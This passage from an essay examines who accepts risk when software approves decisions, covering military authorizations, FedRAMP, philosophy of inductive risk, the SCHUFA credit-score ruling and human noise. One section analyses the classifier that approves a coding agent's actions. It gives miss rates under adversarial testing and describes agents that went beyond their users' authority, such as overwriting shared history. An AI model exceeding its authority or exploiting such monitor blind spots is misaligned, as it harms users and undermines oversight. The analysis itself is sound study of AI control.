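Carroll would take the idea further. Her report makes five proposals to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They should publish which authorizing official covers what, publish the security requirements that matter most, and put their paperwork into a machine-readable format. They should pay for AI "red teams", agents that keep attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They should also experiment with agents that fetch security assessments from other agencies' files, starting on unclassified and unimportant systems.

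The remaining proposal would set an acceptance rule in advance for whole classes of system. Once any military or intelligence official had issued an ATO for a system in such a class, every service could use that system. There would be a "presumption of adequacy", with a short "no list" of exceptions, and an official who wanted a system on that list would have to lobby for it. In Carroll's example, the Army and Navy could use a swarm of AI-controlled drones that the Air Force has authorized without assessing it again. At present each service may demand its own assessment, partly because officials differ in what they require.

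Carroll also gives the best argument against this. She writes that "context dictates risk", so a technology that is acceptable in one setting may be insecure in another, and a new unit's circumstances can make the original assessment out of date. An Air Force official who accepted the drones for guarding an airfield may have known nothing about how the Army would use them. The report relies on the red teams to find such problems after the drones are in use, and it admits that automation bias and inaccurate AI could weaken that safeguard. It rejects the Defense Innovation Board's more radical suggestion to skip the security check beforehand and make vendors pay if something went wrong, even though payment cannot undo a leak of military secrets.

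### Software that approves a coding agent's actions

The same kind of rule operates in seconds with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer, and a cautious user has it ask before each command. People soon stop reading the questions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its agent Claude Code accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they were clearly able to say no.

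In auto mode a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Fixed rules allow many actions without this check, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can easily undo a change. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it would block. It sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or sending private data to outsiders. Users can add rules and exceptions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way, and after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session the system goes back to asking the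 user.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier raised few false alarms but missed a fair number of actions it should have blocked. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a big improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every command.

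Few people seem to do that. Before making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and slip one clearly dangerous command into each person's session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%. The classifier alone stopped 800 commands, the testers alone stopped 6, and 110 got past both. The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more questions.

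The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so real users might be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

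These results are a good reason to prefer the classifier to a tired user, though 11% of clearly dangerous commands still got through. When Apollo Research, a safety company, tested an earlier version with attacks designed to fool it, the miss rate was 12%, which fell to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

### Who decides that a case is low risk?

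A rule settles a case only if the case falls under it. If Meta's rule is that a product must delete location data after 30 days, a program can check this with almost no judgment. Applying a rule that lets "low-risk" changes through takes more judgment, because it mostly consists of deciding which changes are low-risk.

At Meta, the software's decision depends partly on how the product team answers a questionnaire. Suppose a team builds a photo sticker without realising that it lets strangers work out where a child lives. The team answers "no" to the question about location, and the software applies a sound rule to the wrong facts. Cloud providers are in a similar position, but they also have an incentive to call a change adaptive instead of transformative, which saves them at least 30 working days. Carroll describes the same pressure in the military, where "significant" has no precise definition.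 A manager with an urgent update can interpret the word loosely and release the update, or interpret it strictly and wait months.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test that gives some idea of how much depends on the way a coding agent's actions are sorted. The test used 128 scenarios that varied in factors such as how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, or 81%. The summary's figures imply that about 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because the fixed rules had already let them through. The account is second-hand, and the test used an older model and deliberately difficult tasks, so 81% is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the result does suggest that a classifier can't make up for a badly drawn category of actions that nobody checks.

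The classifier's misses are a problem for the claim that the machine only sorts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The people who wrote the rule left the classifier to decide whether the user had consented to that, and it decided wrongly.

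People also write bad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing permissions for commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command whatever, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which comes to much the same thing. Someone who clicks on such a permission to save time has formally allowed the agent to delete a customer database, but has probably never thought about it. If accepting a risk means knowing about it, that user has accepted very little. (Auto mode ignores these broad permissions so that the classifier can look at the commands.)

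It also matters who writes the rule, because the author may not bear the loss if the rule is wrong. A bank that sets a bad lending limit loses its own money. Anthropic wrote the default rules for auto mode, but the user loses the files if those rules fail, and a user who never changed the settings hasn't written a rule. Meta's rules expose its users to risk, and a cloud provider's sorting exposes the agencies, though an agency at least has an official who signed for the risk.

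### New cases, small risks and old rules

Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, so it matters how the rule handles the rest. Sherman says that Meta sends a person anything that its automated review doesn't cover. In auto mode, only the project that the user is working on counts as trusted unless the user adds to the list, so an unfamiliar destination counts as outside. FedRAMP puts any significant change that fits no other category into the adaptive one, so agencies may hear of it as late as ten working days after the provider has finished. Under Carroll's proposal, a new kind of system within an approved class would go ahead unless someone had put it on the "no list". The bank's board could reasonably claim to have accepted only the cases it described, but someone whose rule lets unforeseen cases pass by default has accepted risks without knowing what they are.

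Sending new cases to people works only if something recognises them as new. Current models can reason about a feature that nobody has reviewed before, so Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji go too far when they argue that AI can't recognise new cases because it only repeats patterns from its training. A questionnaire is probably more likely to miss them. If it has no question about a danger, the form for a dangerous new product may look exactly like the form for an old, safe one.

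Small risks can also add up. Imagine a company whose software approves 18,000 changes a year under a rule that each may have at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. If every change is right at the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^18,000 ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. If the limit is one in 10,000, the chance rises to about five in six. A board that would have been happy with each approval might well be unhappy with that total. It could set a limit on the total as well, but then the software would have to keep count, and approving a change in December would depend on what it had approved since January.

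Changes can also interact. One feature lets strangers message teenagers and another suggests accounts that people may know, and each passes review because the reviewer looks at it alone. A provider could also split a transformative change into a dozen adaptive ones, perhaps without meaning to. Auto mode has a partial defence against this, because Anthropic tells the classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action and, if the agent writes a program and then runs it, to judge what the program does.

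Finally, a limit that was sensible when somebody set it can become outdated while the software keeps applying it. FedRAMP gives adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change. That may have been a small change when models only answered questions. It could be a much larger one if the new model can act by itself, but it would still be classed as adaptive.

Both government schemes partly protect against this. The military's continuous authorizations lapse if the system's security declines. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require providers to report every three months on transformative changes and on the weaknesses they have decided to accept. In a preview of the rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) required each agency to read these reports and consider how the changes affect the risk tolerance recorded in its ATO, which is a way of reopening the original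 decision.

Whether people will do this is less certain. Carroll notes that continuous monitoring has been formally required since 2014 but remains one of the least consistently executed parts of the process, because it competes for the same overstretched staff. At a conference covered in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Push to Rethink ATOs as Continuous Risk Management*, Gary Buchanan, the chief information officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that organisations fail to own their risk and often begin without continuous monitoring. Monitoring also mostly checks whether a system still complies with the rule, so somebody has to find the time to ask whether the rule is still a good one.

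### What an audit can show

A natural reply to all these worries is to check a sample of the machine's approvals, as Meta says it does. Suppose that the company with 18,000 automated approvals a year picks 300 at random, has experts go through them thoroughly and finds no mistakes. That sounds reassuring. If the true error rate were 1%, each approval in the sample would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be

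0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 18,000 is 180, so the audit is still compatible with up to 180 wrong approvals a year. After a clean sample, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. To bring the limit down to 18 wrong approvals a year, the experts would have to find no mistakes in about 3,000 cases, a sixth of the work that the company automated.

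The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every wrong approval they review. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 360. They may easily miss that many if they have only the same questionnaire that led to the software's errors.

How much 180 errors matter depends on what they are. If they are stickers with a slightly wrong privacy notice, the company may decide to tolerate them, and a board that knew the figure could fairly claim to have accepted the risk. But a random sample is very likely to miss a rare disaster. If one of the 18,000 approvals is for a feature that will get somebody killed, the chance that the sample of 300 includes it is one in 60.

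## The view that scoring a risk already decides whether it is tolerable

Several philosophers of science argue that nobody can estimate a risk without deciding how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on which mistakes would be worse. A board that sets a limit and lets software apply it usually assumes instead that the estimate is a matter of fact and that values affect only the limit. If the philosophers are right, the people who build and run the scoring have already made part of the board's decision, perhaps without realising it.

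Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave a short and influential version of the argument. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

A laboratory should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people and a bad buckle is only a nuisance. Statistical tests also involve a choice about how sure to be. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level still raises a false alarm about one time in 20, and no amount of data can settle whether that is too often.

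Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. He argued that they needed an answer, even if they reached it by habit or intuition. He was not claiming that scientists think about ethics while they work.

### Reporting the probability instead

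Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should avoid this problem by only reporting how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting it, and leaving the decision to the people who have to act on it.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed its tests, so that it is very probably free of live virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the laboratory simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will be wrong for one of them. Always using the doctor's standard doesn't solve the problem, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. (CVSS scores have this defect when an organisation leaves the optional questions blank, since a worst-case score suits only those with the most to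 lose.)

Jeffrey used a standard rule for the decision itself, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. For example, a skater may think the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the total is 4 − 1 = 3 for skating and 0 for staying on the shore, so the skater should try the ice.

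The same rule gives a limit for tolerating a risk. Suppose that an old chemical tank has a probability *p* of leaking this year. A new lining would cost *C* and remove the risk entirely, and a leak would cause a loss of *L*. Leaving the tank alone costs *p* × *L* on average, so it is the cheaper option when

*p* × *L* < *C*, or *p* < *C* / *L*

If the lining costs £50,000 and a leak would cost £10 million, the limit on the chance of a leak is 50,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.5%. If an engineer estimates the chance at 0.4%, the average loss is £40,000, less than the price of the lining, so the tank passes.

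But the £10 million covers only the clean-up and lost production, and a village downstream drinks from the river. If the company values the harm to the village at another £10 million, the limit drops to 0.25%, the average loss rises to £80,000, and the same tank fails. HSE's test of gross disproportion could also lower the limit. If the company had to spend up to three times what the safety benefit was worth, the limit for the original £10 million loss would be about 0.17%, and the tank would fail even without counting the village. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to its average cost, which makes little sense for a firm that a single leak would bankrupt.

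None of this changes the engineer's 0.4%, so the example seems to favour Jeffrey. The engineer can supply the probability while the company or the village argues about the loss. AI also makes his proposal more practical than it was in 1956, when he admitted that it faced "great practical difficulties". A model can estimate a separate probability for each of 10,000 tanks and repeat the calculation with each owner's values.

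Much scoring software, however, reports a label such as "low risk" instead of a probability. The formula can be run backwards to find the valuation behind that label. If the label changes at 0.5%, whoever chose the cut-off has in effect treated a leak as 200 times as costly as preventing it. That ratio may be reasonable for one tank but badly wrong for the tank next to it.

Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis any more than other kinds, but he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view.

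The objection matters when the evidence is poor. Suppose the inspections of the tank are compatible with anything from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the engineer reports her best guess of 0.4%, the tank passes the original limit, but if she reports the top of the range to be safe, it fails. Reporting the whole range seems most honest, but she still has to decide how wide to make it and when to stop inspecting. Another week of inspections might narrow the range, and whether the extra work is justified depends partly on what a leak would do to the village.

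Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. An engineer filling in an FMEA sheet faces the same problem when she thinks a fault falls between 2 and 3 for occurrence. The sheet has nowhere to record that doubt, so she has to pick a number, and it would be odd to do so without considering which error would be worse.

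### Judgements that come before the probability

Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that the scientist can reach a probability without making value judgements. Douglas (2000) disputes this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She takes the term *inductive risk* from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that researchers run similar risks much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and decide what the data mean. Policy makers rarely hear about these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences themselves.

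Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In a 1978 study that became central to its regulation, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to rats for two years and looked for tumours on slides of their livers. An expert read the same slides again for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so for the paper industry in 1990. Each reading produced different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. After their reading, Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

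A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may leave the public exposed to too much dioxin, while calling them all cancers may impose needless costs on industry. Researchers can normally reduce this problem by hiding which animals received the chemical, so that any leaning towards one error affects all the groups alike. This only partly worked here, because the two higher doses caused liver damage visible on the slides, and most of the doubtful growths were in those same rats.

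Researchers then had to decide what the tumour counts implied about lower doses. There were about 50 female rats at each dose, and those on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats that received none. Some scientists concluded that dioxin has a threshold below which it causes no cancer. But suppose that the lowest dose really gives cancer to one extra rat in 100. The chance that none of 50 rats would get an extra cancer is

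0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

So the experiment would miss the effect more often than not, even though the same rate would mean 10,000 extra cancers in a million people. But nearly all the rats with cancer at the higher doses also had damaged livers. The damage may have caused the cancers, in which case doses too low to damage the liver might be harmless. Countries that assumed such a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Bigger experiments would have helped, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

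In Douglas's account, values affect how much evidence a scientist should demand before risking a particular mistake, but wanting something to be true is still no reason to believe it. A toxicologist may lean towards caution when a growth is hard to classify, but sympathy with the paper industry does not entitle her to call an obvious tumour harmless.

### The separation of assessment from management

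US regulators have treated assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it as separate activities since 1983, when the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report divided risk assessment into four steps: finding out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and what these findings imply about the overall risk. It called deciding what to do about the risk "risk management", in which officials also consider costs, technology and politics. The report recommended that agencies keep the two distinct so that officials could not quietly adjust the science to fit a policy they had already chosen.

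The report was more careful than the summary it is often given, "facts first, values afterwards". It recommended distinguishing two kinds of thinking, not creating two separate organisations, and it acknowledged that assessments contain policy judgements wherever the science leaves a gap. It proposed that agencies write guidelines in advance on which assumption to use in each gap. An analyst would then have less freedom to choose the threshold model for one company's chemical and the no-threshold model for another's. Such a guideline resembles a pre-set acceptance rule, except that it fixes how people estimate risks rather than which risks they may run.

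The Council's later reports connected the two activities more closely. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the people a decision affects should help to determine what the analysts study, since a technically excellent assessment is of little use if it ignores what worries those people. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction but added a planning stage, in which officials and analysts work out together which options the assessment has to inform. A factory choosing between two solvents, for instance, needs a comparison of the two more than a very precise estimate for one.

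These revisions incorporate much of Douglas's argument but keep the separation, with good reason. A regulator who knows that the estimate contains a judgement about doubtful tumours can ask to see the result under the opposite judgement. If one person estimated the risk and decided whether to tolerate it in a single step, others would have nothing to check.

### Scales, definitions and training labels

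Scoring software depends on similar choices, and its users usually know even less about them than a regulator knows about rat livers.

Some of the choices are built into the scale. CVSS version 3.1 gives the same weights to keeping data secret and keeping a system running. A flaw that lets outsiders read every patient's record and one that lets them shut down the hospital's server both score 7.5 if they are equally and extremely easy to exploit. A hospital can correct for this by filling in the Environmental questions, but the published score already reflects somebody's view that the two harms are equally bad.

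The definitions of categories also contain judgments about what is tolerable. A model might predict the chance of a "serious injury" from a warehouse robot. If an injury counts as serious only when the victim spends a night in hospital, a robot that breaks ten fingers a year could score close to zero. The packers would have good reason to complain even if the model were perfectly accurate.

Value judgements in training labels are harder to see. Many models learn from examples that people have sorted into harmful and harmless. Suppose that developers trained a model to find tumours using the 1990 reading of the rat slides. It would learn to draw the line roughly where the majority of those seven pathologists drew it. If it then reported a 30% probability of a tumour, that figure would be closer to the probability that this majority would have voted for one. Following Jeffrey's advice to report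 probabilities would not remove the value judgement, because it is part of what "tumour" means in the training data. A model trained on the 1978 labels might give a different number for the same slide.

Training can also build in a view about which errors are worse. Harmful examples are often rare, so developers may count each one several times to keep the model from missing them. Counting each one ten times makes the model's estimated odds about ten times too high. A case with a true probability of 0.4% has odds of about 1 to 249, which become 10 to 249, so the model's estimate is about 3.9%. Anyone who knows the weighting can correct for it arithmetically. The same method can't undo the labellers' decisions about doubtful examples, because the model's output doesn't show which examples those were or how they were labelled.

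### The SCHUFA judgment

EU data protection law already treats some scores as decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even in those cases, people must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

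The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is about SCHUFA, a German company that uses statistics to score how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what it held on her, it told her the score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to reveal which factors it used or how much each one counted. It also argued, using Jeffrey's division of labour as a legal defence, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

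The Court rejected that defence. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that receives a poor score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The Court held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise borrowers would generally be unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have to explain it because the bank had made the decision, and the bank generally could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

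The judgment left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, which that court seriously doubted. It did not give OQ her loan or outlaw credit scores. In February 2025 the Court went further on explanations, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to know.

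Genicot welcomes the SCHUFA ruling but points out that the same score can count as a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion, and not when another treats it as one factor among many. A credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data, before it knows how its customers will use the scores. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. US law avoids the problem by requiring credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are used.

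Article 22 may still change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Recital 38 of the proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would widen one of the exceptions but would not change the Court's view of what a decision is. According to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states appear to have dropped the change from their own draft. They agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, and the GDPR amendments listed in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* do not include one to Article 22. The European Parliament must agree its own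 position before talks can start, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports, so the existing text remains in force.

### How far the argument reaches

The SCHUFA judgment does not prove that scoring a risk and accepting it are the same act. The Court was interpreting a law that protects individuals from automated decisions about them, and that law usually doesn't cover a score for a chemical tank or a software flaw. Its reasoning also depended on what the banks did. If loan officers had looked at each applicant's income and savings, and often lent to people with poor scores, SCHUFA could have produced the same 85.96% without deciding anything. Whether a score settles the matter therefore depends on whether the people who receive it are really prepared to depart from it, and reviewers may follow a score more closely than they think.

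The philosophical argument doesn't make scoring a risk the same as accepting it either. The doctor and the vet can use the same probability and reach opposite decisions, which would be impossible if the laboratory had already decided for them. After the 1990 reading of the slides, Maine's officials could have kept the old limit on dioxin. The pathologists should answer for how carefully they looked and which way they leaned on doubtful growths, but nobody asked them to permit a discharge into a river, and they had no power to do so.

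The argument also matters less as the evidence improves. Douglas accepts that when a scientist has almost no chance of being wrong, there is little point in considering the consequences of error. Britain had counted its deaths from gas for years, so a careful statistician's attitude to risk would hardly affect the death rate. It could affect the estimate for a new kind of robot a great deal. That is also where organisations may be most tempted to rely on a model, because they have no record of their own to consult. (Plentiful evidence doesn't remove the values in the definitions, since one can count broken fingers very precisely and still leave them out of the score.)

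So someone can estimate a risk without accepting it, but can rarely estimate a poorly understood one without some view about which errors would be worse. This weakens the idea that people set the limits and machines merely apply them more than it weakens the idea that a person must accept the risk. Suppose a company's board sets a limit of 0.5% for its tanks and asks two suppliers for scoring software. One supplier's model gives its best guess and the other's gives a cautious upper estimate, so the same tank scores 0.4% with the first and 0.8% with the second. If the purchasing department picks the first because it is cheaper, the company will run more risk than with the second, without the board having voted for it.

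The board can't examine every training label, but it only needs to ask which way the developers resolved doubtful cases and have them score the tanks again on the opposite assumption. If the 0.4% becomes 0.45%, the choice makes no difference to that tank. If it becomes 2%, the developers have in effect decided whether the tank gets a new lining, and the board should make that decision itself.

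## The view that machines would judge better, and what human sign-off adds

Leaving a decision to the board helps only if the board decides well. Two boards with the same figures for the same tank might disagree, and the same board might decide differently in March than in October. The most radical view of automation is that organisations should therefore hand the judgement itself to machines, even in cases that no rule settles.

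The argument that machines would judge better has two premises. The first is that people judge similar risks very differently, usually without knowing it. The second is that human sign-off, a person's formal approval of a machine's output, often changes nothing. If both are true, human judgement adds errors and sign-off adds mostly delay.

Few writers defend the view in its strongest form. The best-known writer sympathetic to it is Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Sunstein (2022) argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate inconsistency in public agencies and can reduce bias, though they can also perpetuate discrimination if they learn from discriminatory data. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) extends the argument to assessing risks to health, safety and the environment. The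 legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, treat human decision-making as an algorithm too, and ask which kind works better for a given task. These arguments concern the quality of decisions, and someone who accepts them could still want a person to answer for the result.

### Statistical against clinical prediction

The research behind this view is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines a few facts, such as the prisoner's age and number of earlier arrests. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

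Later comparisons mostly agreed, but the advantage is modest. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) quotes Sunstein's figures for the median study, in which formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. In 1,000 cases, the formulas would make 270 mistakes and the clinicians 320. That improvement is worthwhile if the mistakes hurt people, but the formulas are still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

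Sunstein's favourite modern example is bail. American judges decide whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, and in some places the only question is whether the defendant is likely to flee. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that used the information judges have at the hearing. In a lecture published as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein reports that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

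The judges did worst with the most dangerous defendants. They released 48.5% of those whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 62.7% of those released were rearrested. Sunstein argues that judges pay too much attention to the current charge. They see a man with a long record as safe if the police have just caught him shoplifting, and a first offender as dangerous if the charge is serious.

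That is a strong case for letting an algorithm estimate the risk, but a weaker one for letting it decide, because the two headline figures are alternatives. The algorithm can rank the defendants, but the ranking doesn't determine how many to release. Somebody has to choose between less crime and fewer people in jail, or pick a point in between, and Sunstein calls this a political choice.

In the research that Sunstein cites, the top 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they noticed things about the defendant that were not in the data. The algorithm outperformed the other 90%. A court might do better to give the hard cases to the best judges, but it would first have to measure every judge's record to identify them.

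Sunstein told Thought Economics, in *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*, that when lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both inconsistency and bias, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong". This seems right for decisions like bail, where many thousands of past cases have known outcomes, but it is much less clear for a chemical process that nobody has run before.

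### How much people differ

Sunstein wrote the book *Noise* (2021) with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, an expert on business decisions. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements. If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Bias, by contrast, is error that tends to go in the same direction.

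The book's main example is an insurance company whose underwriters price policies by judging how risky each customer is. Several underwriters priced the same cases independently. In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explains the calculation, which divides the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices by the average of the two. If one asks for £7,250 and the other for £12,750, the £5,500 difference is 55% of the £10,000 average.

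strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports a median difference of 55% between an insurer's underwriters, and 43% between its claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, their median answer was 10%. So a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter happened to pick up the file, and the managers probably didn't know.

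This example comes from one company, and the authors chose their examples to make a point. But Sibony also describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical accounts for the same business and found that their valuations differed by 44% on average. Individuals can be inconsistent too. Fingerprint examiners sometimes change their conclusions when they see the same prints again weeks later.

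A machine that always gives the same answer has no noise, but it may have a bias. Statisticians often compare the two by squaring each error and taking the average, which gives

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a tank's true chance of leaking is 0.4% a year. Three engineers estimate it at 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. They are right on average but noisy, with an average squared error of (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) / 3 ≈ 0.027. A machine that always outputs 0.3% has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Its estimate is always too low, but it is a better guide than an engineer picked at random. If the machine always outputs 0.2% instead, its squared error is 0.04, and the company should prefer the engineers.

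Averaging would help the engineers but not the machine. If the company asks all three and takes the average, it gets 0.4%, which is exactly right in this tidy example and would usually be closer than a single estimate in a real one. Asking the machine three times gives 0.3% three times. Sibony recommends averaging independent judgements as a remedy for noise, so the evidence on noise supports using several people as well as using a machine, although several people cost more. (Language models are not free of noise either, because they can answer the same question differently on different occasions.)

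### Disagreement between vulnerability scorers

People who score software flaws with CVSS are inconsistent, even though the system gives them definitions and a formula. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), 59 professional users volunteered to score the same flaws again after nine months, and 68% of them put a flaw at a different severity level the second time, such as high instead of medium.

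It doesn't follow that 68% of the scores changed. The researchers planned to give each person four flaws. If each rating has a one in four chance of moving to another level, the chance that at least one of the four moves is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

One in four is still a lot for a system meant to give every user the same result. Wunder and colleagues found that the errors had more to do with ambiguous questions in CVSS than with a scorer's experience, and 30% of the 196 people in their main survey had never read the documentation. Clearer questions might remove some of the noise without any AI.

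Organisations also disagree. Many software makers and security firms publish their own scores, often for flaws that the US government's database scores too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared 43,997 flaws that had both kinds of score and found that the scores differed for 26,931 (61%). When software makers disagreed with the database, they tended to score their own flaws higher, by about 1.2 points out of 10, which is enough to turn a "high" flaw into a "critical" one.

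Zhang and colleagues also checked whether scorers contradicted themselves. They grouped Microsoft's flaws that had the same description, type of weakness and product. In 75 of the 159 groups, Microsoft had answered the CVSS questions differently from one flaw to another. A customer reading the descriptions could not have told why one flaw was more urgent than another.

Some of these differences are justified, however. A company that distributes the Linux operating system may switch on a protection that makes a flaw harder to exploit, so a lower score is correct for its version. Software makers also know things about their products that they leave out of the public description. A machine that gave every version the same score would remove the disagreement by ignoring this information.

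The disagreement also seems to be shrinking. Before 2025, 48% of the scoring organisations typically differed from the government database on at least one question, and the figure has since dropped to 16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fuller descriptions may explain the drop. But they count a flaw as agreed if the database has no score of its own for it, so part of the drop may be only because the database is overloaded and scores fewer flaws.

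Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four scoring systems to 600 Microsoft flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. We can infer little about human judgement from this, because the systems measure different things. One of them predicts whether anybody will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, which CVSS is not designed to do.

### Shopping for a lenient official

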